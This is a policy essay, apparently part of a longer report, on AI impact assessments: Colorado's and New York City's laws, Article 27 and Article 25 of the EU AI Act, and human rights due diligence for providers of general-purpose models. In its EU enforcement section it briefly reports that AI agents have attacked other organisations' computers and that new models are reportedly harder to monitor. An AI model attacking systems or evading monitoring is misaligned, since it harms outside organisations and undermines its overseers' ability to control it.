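The 2025 questions come closer to this. Officials must say whether some groups will bear the most significant negative effects, what share of clients the system will cover, and whether anyone could lose by being left out. Before launch, they must also say whether they found performance differences between groups and whether those differences are justified. These answers are much more useful than the total, which, like any average, can hide differences between groups.

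The same revision added questions about the model itself, including whether it is "generative". The examples given are linear discriminant analysis and naive Bayes, older statistical methods for sorting data into categories, so an official who has bought a chatbot will not recognise it there. The official must also describe the model and explain why the department chose it, which is more helpful because a reader can then connect a particular model with a particular decision.

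### Colorado's retreat from assessment

Colorado tried to apply the idea to private companies as well as government. Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" in areas such as education, employment, lending, housing, insurance and health care. It split the work between the developers of these systems and the organizations that used them.

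Developers had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination. They had to tell deployers about the training data, the system's limits and its intended uses, including what deployers would need for their own assessments. Deployers had to run a risk-management programme and complete an impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, its data and outputs, and any known or foreseeable risk of discrimination. People who received an adverse decision were to get an explanation, a chance to correct their data and an appeal.

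The developer's duty was hard to apply to general-purpose models because it concerned risks from the "intended and contracted uses" of a high-risk system. A company that sold a model for almost any purpose, and never mentioned hiring, could say that hiring was neither an intended nor a contracted use. The statute also excluded chatbots that answer questions under an acceptable-use policy, unless somebody made them a substantial factor in a consequential decision. In that case most of the burden fell on the deployer, who might have bought the model knowing very little about it. Europe's fundamental rights impact assessment also falls on deployers, though on a narrower set.

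Polis signed the bill, but in his signing statement he worried that it would create a complicated compliance regime for companies, and objected that it regulated discriminatory results regardless of intent. Businesses complained about cost and about vague terms such as "substantial factor". Consumer and labour groups replied that a rejected applicant rarely knows that software was involved and can't prove a pattern from her own rejection, so someone with access to the data has to look for one. A ten-page form is a nuisance to an employer with one screening tool, but without some check of this kind, nobody may ever compare rejection rates across groups.

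At a special session in August 2025, Colorado legislators argued over how developers and deployers should share liability. They failed to agree on a rewrite, so they postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that criticised the Colorado law by name, on the ground that it might force AI models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The order also set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

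Colorado enacted SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the postponed start date. From January 2027, it replaces the assessments with notices, record-keeping and review of decisions.

The new approach has an advantage for unknown uses, because a deployer doesn't have to predict anything to tell an applicant that software influenced a decision, keep the record and let her ask for a review. These steps work as well for a new use as for one the developer advertised.

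This approach doesn't show how groups are treated overall. Suppose a lender's software refuses 30 percent of creditworthy applicants from one group and 15 percent from another. Every refused applicant can receive a correct notice, and some can win on review, while the gap remains. Each applicant sees only their own refusal. A regulator or the lender could find the gap by adding up the records by group, but that is a separate task that someone has to be told to do.

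### New York's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires that calculation for one type of decision. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or a promotion must have had an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

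The auditor works out a selection rate for each group, meaning the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward, and then divides:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 120 of 300 men and 60 of 200 women, the selection rates are 40 and 30 percent, and the ratio for women is 0.75. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The calculation covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations such as Hispanic women.

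New York City set no minimum ratio. Federal employment guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but an employer in the city may publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool. Publicity, or the fear of a discrimination claim, is meant to make employers act on a low ratio.

The ratio is easy to calculate and hard to manipulate, but it leaves a lot out. It doesn't cover age or disability. It also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good candidates, so software that chose 30 percent of each group at random would get a perfect 1.0. And when an auditor pools the records of several employers that use the same product, the average can hide one employer's poor ratio.

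A general-purpose model doesn't have an impact ratio of its own. If an employer pastes CVs into a chatbot and asks for a mark out of ten, an auditor can calculate a ratio for that instruction, those vacancies and those applicants. If the employer rewrites the instruction, or uses it to hire nurses instead of accountants, that ratio may no longer hold. The model's provider could publish ratios from tests of some sample instructions, but a candidate in New York would still not know how the employer's own procedure treated people like her.

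Even for ordinary hiring software, few audits reached the public. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as a job-seeker might. They found 18 audit reports, a rate of under 5 percent, and 13 notices to candidates. This rate doesn't measure lawbreaking, because the duty applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. A missing report could therefore mean that the employer used no such tool, had decided its tool didn't count, or was ignoring the law. The researchers called this "null compliance" because nobody outside the company can tell which.

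In a 2025 audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, the New York State Comptroller reviewed 32 companies that the city department responsible for the law had already checked. The department had found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases. Some of the silence the students met was therefore probably non-compliance, which the city was poorly placed to detect.

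*Auditing Work* (2024), by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, helps to explain why. The 16 experts and practitioners interviewed for it described unclear definitions of the tools and of an independent auditor, and difficulty getting data. Employers with a bad ratio also have an incentive to decide that their tool is out of scope, because they then don't have to publish evidence against themselves. The temptation is greater with a general-purpose chatbot, which a manager can easily describe as a writing aid.

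### Whether filling in a form helps people foresee harm

All these rules rest on the assumption that people who complete an assessment will notice harms they would otherwise have missed. There is surprisingly little evidence on whether they do. Johnson and Heidari tested this in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) with 38 students on a university course on AI ethics. They put the students in teams and gave them roles such as machine-learning scientist or product manager. Each team completed one of three existing impact assessments for one of two imagined generative AI systems, and the students answered questionnaires before and after.

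The exercise changed how some participants saw the risks of such systems, and how much responsibility they thought AI experts had for dealing with them. Participants also criticised the forms' format and content, and doubted whether the activity could foresee and prevent harm.

This is modest support. The students were taking an ethics course, so they may have been unusually willing to look for problems, and no product launch depended on their answers. More importantly, the researchers measured opinions, and filling in a form can make people more worried without making them better informed. Because the systems were imaginary, nobody could check whether the harms a team listed would have happened, or which ones it had missed.

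A harder test would use a system whose results are already known. Amsterdam's welfare tool would be a good choice because the city's adjustments reduced one gap between groups, but others then appeared in the live pilot. Researchers could give several teams only the information that officials had before the pilot, ask each team which groups the tool would wrongly flag, and compare the answers with what happened. They could then repeat the exercise with a general-purpose model as it was at release, and count how many of its later uses the teams had thought of.

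## European law: who must assess a model sold for any use

Canada, Colorado and New York City wrote rules for organisations that know which decision they are making. The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has such rules too, but it also puts duties on companies that make general-purpose models, however customers use them. A company that sells one chatbot for every purpose can therefore have duties under two parts of the Act. Whether the more demanding part applies depends largely on how the company describes its product.

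### Duties on systems, models and deployers

For AI systems, the Act starts from the intended purpose, the use that the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents describe. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including education, employment and access to essential services, and a system intended for one of these uses is normally "high-risk". Examples on the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, include software that scores exams, sorts CVs or produces credit scores.

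The provider of a high-risk system must do most of the assessing. Before selling the system, it must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, examine the training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and write instructions that explain the system's limits to deployers. The maker of a CV-sorter can do this because it knows that the system will affect job applicants and that the harm to look for is a wrong rejection.

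The duties on general-purpose models apply however a model is used. Every provider has to document its model under Article 53, and providers of the most capable models also have to deal with "systemic risks" under Article 55. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) summarizes the Act as regulating systems according to their risks and models according to their capabilities. OpenAI therefore has to consider both sets of rules, one for ChatGPT and the other for the model inside it.

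Some deployers must themselves carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). This is the part of the Act that comes closest to requiring anyone to identify who loses.

### What Article 27 asks for

Article 27 of the AI Act lists six things a deployer must set out before it first uses a high-risk system (full text in AI Act Service Desk, *Article 27*). The right-hand column applies them to a bank that uses AI to judge applicants for personal loans.

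| What the deployer must set out | What a bank might write |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose | The system rates each applicant before a loan officer decides |
| How long and how often it will use the system | For every application over the next two years |
| The categories of people and groups likely to be affected | Applicants, including recent migrants with a short credit history |
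| The specific risks of harm to them, taking account of the provider's information | Wrong refusals, or worse terms than the applicant deserves |
| How humans will oversee the system, according to the provider's instructions | A loan officer reads the file before any refusal |
| What it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | A second officer reconsiders the case |

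The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products. Article 27 doesn't require the deployer to publish them, so outsiders may not be able to check a bank's reasoning as they can with a Canadian form.

These six items contain much of what a distributional assessment needs, but they don't require the bank to calculate how harm is distributed between groups. Suppose the bank receives 20,000 applications a year from creditworthy people, 2,000 of them recent migrants, and the system wrongly refuses 8 percent of the migrants and 4 percent of everyone else. It then wrongly refuses 160 migrants and 720 others, and 80 of those migrants would have got their loans if the migrants' error rate had also been 4 percent. The bank has to report its volume of use, name the groups and describe the risk, but no item explicitly requires it to report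 the two error rates. The items also don't require it to report how loan officers performed without the system or which applicants gain from faster decisions.

Article 27 also leaves out many deployers. It covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, for nearly all the uses in Annex III. It covers other private firms only if they use AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. It exempts all deployers of systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and road traffic, and of systems that count as high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product.

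Most private employers therefore don't need a FRIA, even though hiring software is high-risk. Article 27 covers a town hall that sorts 50 CVs a year but not a supermarket chain that sorts 50,000. The supermarket still has to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to a competent person and tell applicants that it uses such a system in decisions about them. Data protection law may require a separate assessment. But the supermarket can mostly rely on whatever the provider has done to compare groups of applicants.

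The letting agency in the earlier example might not have to do an assessment at all. Annex III doesn't list tenant screening as such, so the agency's screening software would be high-risk only if it fell under another heading, most plausibly because it judged applicants' creditworthiness.

A covered deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA for a similar case, or on an assessment the provider has already made. This could help a small bank avoid starting from scratch. But two banks can use the same system on very different customers. If the first lends mainly to salaried employees, its assessment may not mention the irregular incomes of the second bank's self-employed applicants.

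### When "any use" includes the high-risk ones

All of this depends on somebody classifying the system as high-risk, which is difficult for a product without a definite purpose. A provider might argue that a chatbot sold for almost anything wasn't intended for any particular use listed in Annex III, an argument Colorado's first law would have allowed.

Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, authorities are to treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. This applies particularly to uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do. A provider that says nothing about credit scoring may therefore be treated as having sold a system intended for it.

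Under the same paragraph, merely excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's overall presentation, examples or product positioning promote that use. The provider has to describe the limits clearly, concretely and consistently in its contracts, usage policy, advertising and technical documents. For example, a company whose terms forbid using its chatbot for hiring decisions shouldn't also publish a story about a recruiter who shortlists candidates with it.

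Such stories easily get into marketing. OpenAI advertises the extra hires that Indeed achieved with its models. Indeed built that product, so the example wouldn't by itself settle how to classify ChatGPT, but a sales department that advertises one hiring tool may not think to leave hiring out of its marketing for another product.

The Act's preamble supports paragraph 12 of the guidelines by accepting that a general-purpose system can be high-risk by itself. However, the legal definition of intended purpose refers to a "specific context and conditions of use", and a provider could argue in court that a brochure offering help with everything doesn't specify any context. The European Commission acknowledges that its guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In the meantime, each provider classifies its own system, supervised by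 the national authorities.

A provider that accepted the high-risk label for every use in Annex III would have to examine the risks of its chatbot in exam marking, asylum cases, police work and so on. Few companies are likely to volunteer for this when they can rewrite their documents to exclude those uses, so paragraph 12 will probably lead mainly to more thorough exclusions rather than more assessments.

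That isn't necessarily bad, because a bank that reads a clear exclusion may instead buy a specialised product whose provider has assessed it for lending. But paragraph 12 concerns what a provider writes, and doesn't require the provider to check whether customers comply. In the tenant-screening example, the value of a ban depended on how many landlords would evade it, which can't be learned from whether a provider's documents are consistent.

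### One chatbot at a loan desk

Suppose a company sells a general chatbot, and loan officers at a bank start pasting in applicants' payslips and bank statements and asking it to rate their creditworthiness out of ten. This use falls under Annex III because the applicants are individuals; rating a limited company would not. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, so a tool that rates applicants would be unlikely to qualify.

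The bank needs a FRIA regardless of how the chatbot came to be used at the loan desk. But how that happened affects who has to do the provider's work and how much the bank can learn from it.

| How the chatbot reaches the loan desk | Provider of the high-risk system | What the bank can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| The company sells it for any task and excludes nothing | The chatbot company | Instructions and risk information covering credit decisions |
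| The terms exclude credit decisions, but the advertising promotes them | The chatbot company | The same, once the company accepts that the system is high-risk |
| Every document excludes credit decisions, and the bank goes ahead anyway | Probably the bank | Its own tests and any general documentation |
| A software firm builds a credit-scoring product on the model | The software firm | The software firm's instructions and risk information |

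The third row follows from Article 25. A firm becomes the provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. The bank would then have to manage risks, examine data and write technical documentation for software it didn't make. The rule can't apply in the first two rows, because there the chatbot was already high-risk when the bank bought it. So whether the provider's duties stay with the chatbot company or pass to the bank depends on the company's own exclusion.

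The exclusion that protects the company under paragraph 12 can also leave the bank without the information it needs for its assessment. When a new firm takes over as provider, Article 25 normally requires the original provider to cooperate and hand over the necessary information and technical access. But the duty to hand over documentation does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

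Readers may feel little sympathy for a bank that ignored its supplier's terms, but the applicants didn't choose the chatbot. A wrong refusal harms them just as much in the third row as in the first, although in the third row the firm responsible for preventing it may know almost nothing about how the model was trained.

It is also unclear what counts as changing a system's purpose. The bank in this example hasn't altered any software, and its managers may not know what the loan officers are typing. On a natural reading, an organised practice of scoring applicants with the chatbot gives it a new purpose, but a one-off experiment by a single officer might not. The European Commission said in May 2026 that it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which would explain in more detail when each of the article's conditions applies.

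In the fourth row, the software firm has a better chance of getting information, because Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the help the provider needs. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines for model providers, a company that integrates a model without modifying it has only the duties that apply to systems, not those that apply to models.

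### New dates and unfinished guidance

None of these duties on credit-scoring systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in mid-2026 the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties begins |
| 15 January 2027 | Comments close on the draft FRIA template |
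| 2 December 2027 | Duties on Annex III systems begin, including the FRIA |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products begin |

The delay happened partly because the European standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards that providers were meant to follow. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament briefing, they published one standard, on providers' quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

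Under the Act's transitional rules, a high-risk system that was on the market before a cut-off date comes under these duties only if its design changes significantly. This exemption fits a scoring program that a bank installed years ago and has hardly changed. It is less clear whether it covers a chatbot whose provider replaces the underlying model every few months, since each replacement could count as a significant change. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

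The guidance isn't finished either. The Commission published the draft classification guidelines on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline. It extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. By early December it appeared not to have adopted that version or published the guidelines on Article 25. Paragraph 12 therefore remains a proposal, and there is no official explanation of Article 25, which determines when a bank becomes a provider.

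On 16 November 2026 the European Commission opened a consultation on a draft FRIA questionnaire for deployers, described in its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, wrote the questionnaire with help from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. An explanatory notice covers which deployers need an assessment, when they must do it, and how their duty relates to the provider's. Deployers will have to use the final template once the Commission adopts it.

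The questions follow the structure of Article 27, so they begin with the deployer's own process. This is sensible even for a general-purpose model, because the bank already knows what it wants the model to do. The items on risks and oversight are harder to answer, because they refer the deployer to the provider's information, and a provider that has excluded lending has no instructions for it. A bank that has become the provider under Article 25 would have to write those instructions itself before consulting them as a deployer.

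A trial could show how often this happens. The AI Office invited deployers to test the draft on one of their own systems, and said it might select participants to balance areas of use, sizes and types of organisation, and countries. It didn't list the kind of model behind the system as a criterion. If every tester used a conventional scoring program, the trial would provide little evidence about chatbots.

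The form also allows different methods of judging how serious a risk is. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) proposes a method for EU-funded researchers, though the note isn't official guidance.

### Whether discrimination is a systemic risk

Until December 2027, the Act covers a general chatbot's unknown uses mainly through its duties on models. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour; to assess and reduce systemic risks across the EU; to protect the models against cyberattack; and to report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

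Providers can show how they meet these duties by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. According to the law firm BCLP, signatories send the AI Office a report on a model's systemic risks before putting the model on the market. They also have to decide who inside the company is responsible for those risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the owners, and checking independently that the arrangement works. Data & Society considers it essential to have a person who can change the plan, and assigning these roles partly meets that requirement for the provider's own decisions.

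The Act defines a systemic risk partly by its effects, which can include harm to fundamental rights that spreads at scale through the chain of companies using a model. Discrimination can fit that definition. If most of a country's banks relied on a model that scored applicants lower for having foreign-sounding names, those applicants would have few other banks to turn to, much like renters when all landlords use the same screening tool.

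But the definition also requires the risk to be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Simple software can discriminate too, as Amsterdam's welfare tool did, so a provider could argue that bias in lending isn't specific to advanced models, however many people it harms. One answer is that only a very capable model would do enough tasks well for banks, employers and landlords all to adopt it. This is reasonable, but it depends on treating wide adoption as a consequence of capability, which a regulator might not accept.

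The Code does little to settle the question. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It mentions non-discrimination only as an example of what a provider should consider when looking for other systemic risks. A provider could consider discrimination, decide it isn't a systemic risk for its model, and stop there without comparing any groups.

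Following the Code doesn't guarantee that a provider has complied with the Act. According to the European Parliament briefing, only following formal European standards gives a provider a legal presumption of compliance. By October 2026, the Commission hadn't requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

Enforcement has so far concentrated on other dangers. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. These questions are urgent because AI agents have attacked other organisations' computers, but the answers wouldn't show how a model affects people such as a bank's rejected applicants.

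Three civil-society groups complained in an open letter, which Uuk also describes, that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to verify test results and how much computing a company uses. Any conclusion that discrimination isn't a systemic risk would have the same weakness, because the provider makes that judgement and holds most of the evidence.

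### The argument over passing responsibility down

The EU has assigned much of the rights assessment to deployers, who may not be ready for it. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed people who develop and use high-risk AI for a report it published in December 2025. Many of them considered data protection and, to some extent, bias, but had no systematic way to assess effects on other rights. Interviews can't establish how common this is, but they suggest that a bank could fill in every box of the new template and still miss something important, such as whether a rejected applicant has a realistic way to challenge the decision.

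Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but a parliamentary committee there has objected to leaving risks with deployers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concludes that large technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. The committee argues that these organisations often have less power and money, and aren't in the best position to identify risks or prevent harm.

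The committee found that British laws apply to AI mainly when somebody deploys it, and that regulators can't test a system before release or block it. According to *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the UK Parliament's announcement of the report, the committee wants a law requiring due diligence from everyone in the supply chain, with duties depending on each organisation's role and the gravity of the risk. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval in advance. The committee thought the EU's AI Act might be a useful "point of departure" for defining the duties, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026).

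The EU's version would address only part of the committee's complaint. It puts duties on model providers, and paragraph 12 would stop a company from advertising a use in one place and disclaiming it in another. But Article 25 still lets a careful company pass the duties for a high-risk use to its customer.

There is a good case for leaving much of the assessment to deployers, because only they know the context. Drawing on his work with privacy and security teams, Kumar explains in *The FRIA is coming* that what an AI tool can read depends on the permissions an organisation gives it once it is connected to email, personnel files or legal documents. Two banks can buy the same chatbot, and one may let it search years of customer correspondence while the other lets it see only the application form. The company selling the chatbot can't assess the effect on applicants' privacy at either bank without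 knowing what the bank lets it read.

English law already reflects a similar view. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement on liability for harm caused by AI. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports the taskforce's conclusion that developers of general-purpose models are unlikely in most circumstances to be liable for unforeseeable uses, while those who build an application may owe duties if they know its specific context. The opposite rule would be hard to defend, because a company can't take precautions against a use that nobody could have predicted. If it had to pay for every such use, it might sell only to customers large enough to insure it.

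This defence is limited, because many harmful uses are easy to foresee. A company that sells a chatbot to banks can guess that some loan officers will ask it about borrowers, and it can ask the banks how often this happens.

According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*, the taskforce also expects companies in the chain to divide liability mainly through contracts. Two large firms can negotiate such a contract on fairly equal terms, but a credit union with six employees will usually have to accept the terms it is offered, which is the imbalance the committee complained about. The borrower isn't a party to the contract.

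As with tenant screening, the bank can check the results for its own applicants, but the chatbot company is better placed to test the model. The company can test once, for all banks, whether the model scores identical finances differently when only the applicant's name changes. But a company that has consistently ruled out use of its model for lending has little legal reason to run this test, and if it does, Article 25 doesn't oblige it to share the results with the bank.

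## Human rights due diligence by model companies

Human rights due diligence is a company's continuing process of finding, addressing, tracking and reporting its effects on human rights. The standard version comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles apply to every company but aren't legally binding. If a model company has consistently ruled out using its chatbot for lending and a bank uses it to assess borrowers anyway, the company may have few duties under the AI Act. But the bank is still its customer, and due diligence starts from that relationship.

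Due diligence can begin before anyone knows what a product is for. According to the United Nations, it covers harms that a company may cause or contribute to through its own activities, and harms linked to its products or services through its business relationships. The company should start as early as possible in a new activity or relationship and continue because the risks change. A model provider can therefore start with its list of customers, then review the risks again when it releases a new version or when customers start doing something new.

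Model companies can't get far with human rights due diligence without learning how their models are used. The first step, under the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, is to work out how a company's activity could affect particular people in a particular setting. No provider can do that separately for thousands of customers, but the Principles allow a company in this position to identify the general areas where the risk is greatest and examine those first.

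### A letting agency as the customer

Suppose a letting agency buys access to a general-purpose model and uses it to score rental applicants. The provider first has to find out about this, by asking the agency or checking its own records. Then it has to work out whom the scores might harm, paying special attention to groups that are already vulnerable, and consult those people. The provider has no contact with the applicants, so it might have to consult a tenants' union or a housing charity instead, which the Principles accept when direct consultation isn't possible.

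Under the Principles, the provider should next give someone at the right level responsibility for the problem, and a budget. That person could have engineers test whether a foreign-sounding name lowers an applicant's score, and correct the model if it does. She could also use the provider's leverage, meaning its ability to change what the agency does. A provider that can cut off the agency's access has a lot of leverage, unlike one that has published the model for download. Before cutting the agency off, a provider should consider the consequences, since the agency may switch to a worse model.

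The provider then has to track whether its response worked. Its own tests might show that names no longer affect scores, but the agency might still refuse 9 percent of good applicants from one group and 5 percent of the rest, perhaps because it also marks people down for short address histories. Only the agency can see those refusals, so the provider would need a contract that requires the agency to report them.

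The provider should give outsiders enough information to judge whether its response was adequate. The test results and the two refusal rates might be enough, but a statement that it takes fairness seriously wouldn't be. Under the Principles, companies whose work carries a risk of severe harm should report formally, though they need not disclose legitimate commercial secrets.

The last step is remedy, and what the provider owes a wrongly rejected applicant depends on how it was involved.

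| Involvement | Example | What the provider should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | The model reveals one applicant's bank details to another customer | Stop the harm and provide a remedy |
| It contributes to the harm | The provider promotes the model for tenant screening, although its own tests show that foreign-sounding names lower the score | Stop contributing, help to provide a remedy, and use its leverage over the agency |
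| It is only linked to the harm | The agency screens tenants against the provider's terms, and the provider had no reason to expect it | Use its leverage over the agency, with no duty to provide a remedy itself |

Due diligence guidance for AI from the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, explains when a company contributes to harm done by others. The contribution must be substantial, and making it easier for someone else to do harm can count. In one scenario, a vendor sells software that monitors workers' messages and flags negative remarks about their employer. The buyer, reportedly already fined for unlawful union-busting, uses it to dismiss people it suspects of organising a union. The OECD treats the vendor as a contributor because the intended use was likely to do harm, the design lacked safeguards and the buyer's record was a warning sign. But when a university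 obtains the same software, supposedly for a study, and secretly monitors its own staff, the vendor isn't a contributor, because the stated use was harmless and the university gave no cause for suspicion.

A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so more depends on what the provider could foresee and what it knew about the customer. Banning a use in the terms of service helps the provider's case but isn't decisive. If the provider learns that a letting agency is ignoring the ban and does nothing, it may in time go from being linked to the harm to contributing to it. This gives providers some reason to avoid finding out about violations. But the OECD says companies should also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which would include letting agents asking a chatbot about applicants.

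### Rating one right for two uses

A company that can't address every harm at once should begin with the most severe. Severity depends on how grave the harm is for the victim (scale), how many people it affects (scope), and how reversible it is. Losing a home is grave, and hard to undo once somebody else has moved in. Under the Principles, companies should also prioritize harms that would become irreversible if the response were delayed. The OECD adds likelihood to the comparison.

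The Principles contain no formula for combining these parts. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) sets out elements of a template for the assessment that Article 27 of the Act requires. Mantelero's May 2026 note for the European Commission's research directorate contains a full method, as described in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026). Under this method, the assessor rates each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, after considering the likelihood of harm, its reach, its gravity and the difficulty of repair.

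The table applies these four factors to one right, freedom from discrimination, for two uses of the same model. The facts and ratings are invented.

| Factor | Tutoring in schools | Tenant screening |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Medium: explanations are sometimes worse for pupils who write in a second language | High: tests show lower scores for foreign-sounding names |
| Reach | Medium: some schools in the city use it | High: most letting agencies in the city use it |
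| Gravity | Medium: a pupil falls behind in one subject | High: a family loses a home |
| Difficulty of repair | Medium: a term of extra lessons | High: the flat has gone |
| Result for this right | Medium | High |

All the factors within each use have the same rating here, so the result is obvious. With mixed ratings, the assessor has to apply a rule for combining levels and explain the judgement, because the method gives no numerical score. Assessors also may not average across rights. If low counted as 1 and very high as 4, a system rated very high for one right and low for four others would average 1.6, which rounds to medium and hides the one result that ought to stop the project. Canada's questionnaire has this weakness because it adds points for computer links to points for effects on people.

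Mantelero's method still leaves a gap for a distributional assessment, because a rating of "high" for freedom from discrimination doesn't show who faces the risk. In the screening example, an applicant with a local name and a long address history may face hardly any. The assessor would have to rate the risk separately for each group and record the numbers behind each rating where they exist.

The Catalan Data Protection Authority has turned a closely related method into free software. Rijo (2026) reports in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* that Mantelero led the working group behind the method, and that the authority's partners tried it on four real cases before the software came out in October 2026. The user describes a system, selects the rights it affects, gives four ratings for each, and enters measures to reduce the risk. The program then calculates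 the remaining risk. If the letting agency had an employee reread every application before refusing it, the likelihood of discrimination might fall from high to medium, but losing the flat would be just as grave.

The Catalan form has one box for listing the AI models a system uses, with GPT-4 as an example. A general-purpose model therefore appears on the form only as a component of someone else's system. This works for the letting agency, which can fill in the remaining boxes, but the model's provider would have to leave most of them empty.

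### What stands in for the affected people

BSR, a consultancy and business network whose members include Google and Microsoft, assessed generative AI as a whole in *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025). The report concludes that the scope of any harm (how many people it affects) is almost always likely to be very large, because so many people use these products. But scale (how grave the harm is) and the possibility of repair depend so much on context that they are difficult to judge in advance. This is a serious problem for ranking harms by severity, because until the use is known, scope is much the same for every harm and an assessor can't say much about scale or repair.

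Assessors therefore need indirect ways to identify who may be affected. One is to start from a list of uses that regulators already consider dangerous. The OECD's list includes marking exams, sorting CVs, credit scoring, asylum decisions and, more recently, mental health advice and companionship. A provider can assume that some customers will use its model for each of these purposes and ask who would be affected. The list doesn't specifically include tenant screening, so a provider that followed it too literally could miss letting agencies that screen tenants.

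Another substitute is a set of reasons why people are vulnerable. BSR uses four, which also work for renting:

- Laws may favour one group over another, for instance by requiring extra checks on migrants.
- Social prejudice may lead landlords to avoid an ethnic minority.
- Circumstances such as poverty may leave people without a deposit.
- Some people need to stay hidden, such as a woman who has fled a violent partner and can't explain a gap in her address history.

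An assessor could easily overlook the woman in the last example, because no test set is likely to label her and she has good reason not to complain. Working through the four reasons gives the assessor at least a chance of thinking of her before release.

Reports of misuse of similar systems can provide some evidence about likelihood, and current usage figures can provide some about scope. Organisations that represent vulnerable people can explain how a wrong answer would affect them. A provider can use this evidence to decide where to look, but not to work out how many women in hiding will apply for a flat through an agency that uses its model.

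### What international guidance asks of model providers

B-Tech, the UN human rights office's project on technology companies, has published several papers on generative AI. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI*, the papers treat thorough due diligence by the developers of advanced foundation models as an important basis for managing risk along the whole value chain. This gives model companies a larger role than they might choose, because they can't excuse themselves merely because a customer made the final decision.

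The OECD's guidance is more practical. It was published on 19 February 2026, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The guidance recognises that the provider of a general-purpose system may be linked to harms caused by hundreds or thousands of customers, and suggests that the provider sort its sales by risk. The provider would set criteria for risky sales, train its sales staff to spot them, and investigate further before approving them. For example, a bakery that wants help with its newsletter could sign up in a minute, while a letting agency would have to explain whether it planned to score applicants.

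The provider can also release a model in stages, limit what some customers may do with it, or suspend it. The provider should periodically reassess customers, since an agency that signed up to write advertisements may later start screening tenants.

Sorting sales works best when the provider deals with its customers directly. It would miss an agency that bought its screening tool from a property-software firm, or an employee who used a personal account. According to BSR, a firm that builds on a model may also struggle to learn enough about it to reduce the risks if the firm has no direct relationship with the model's developer.

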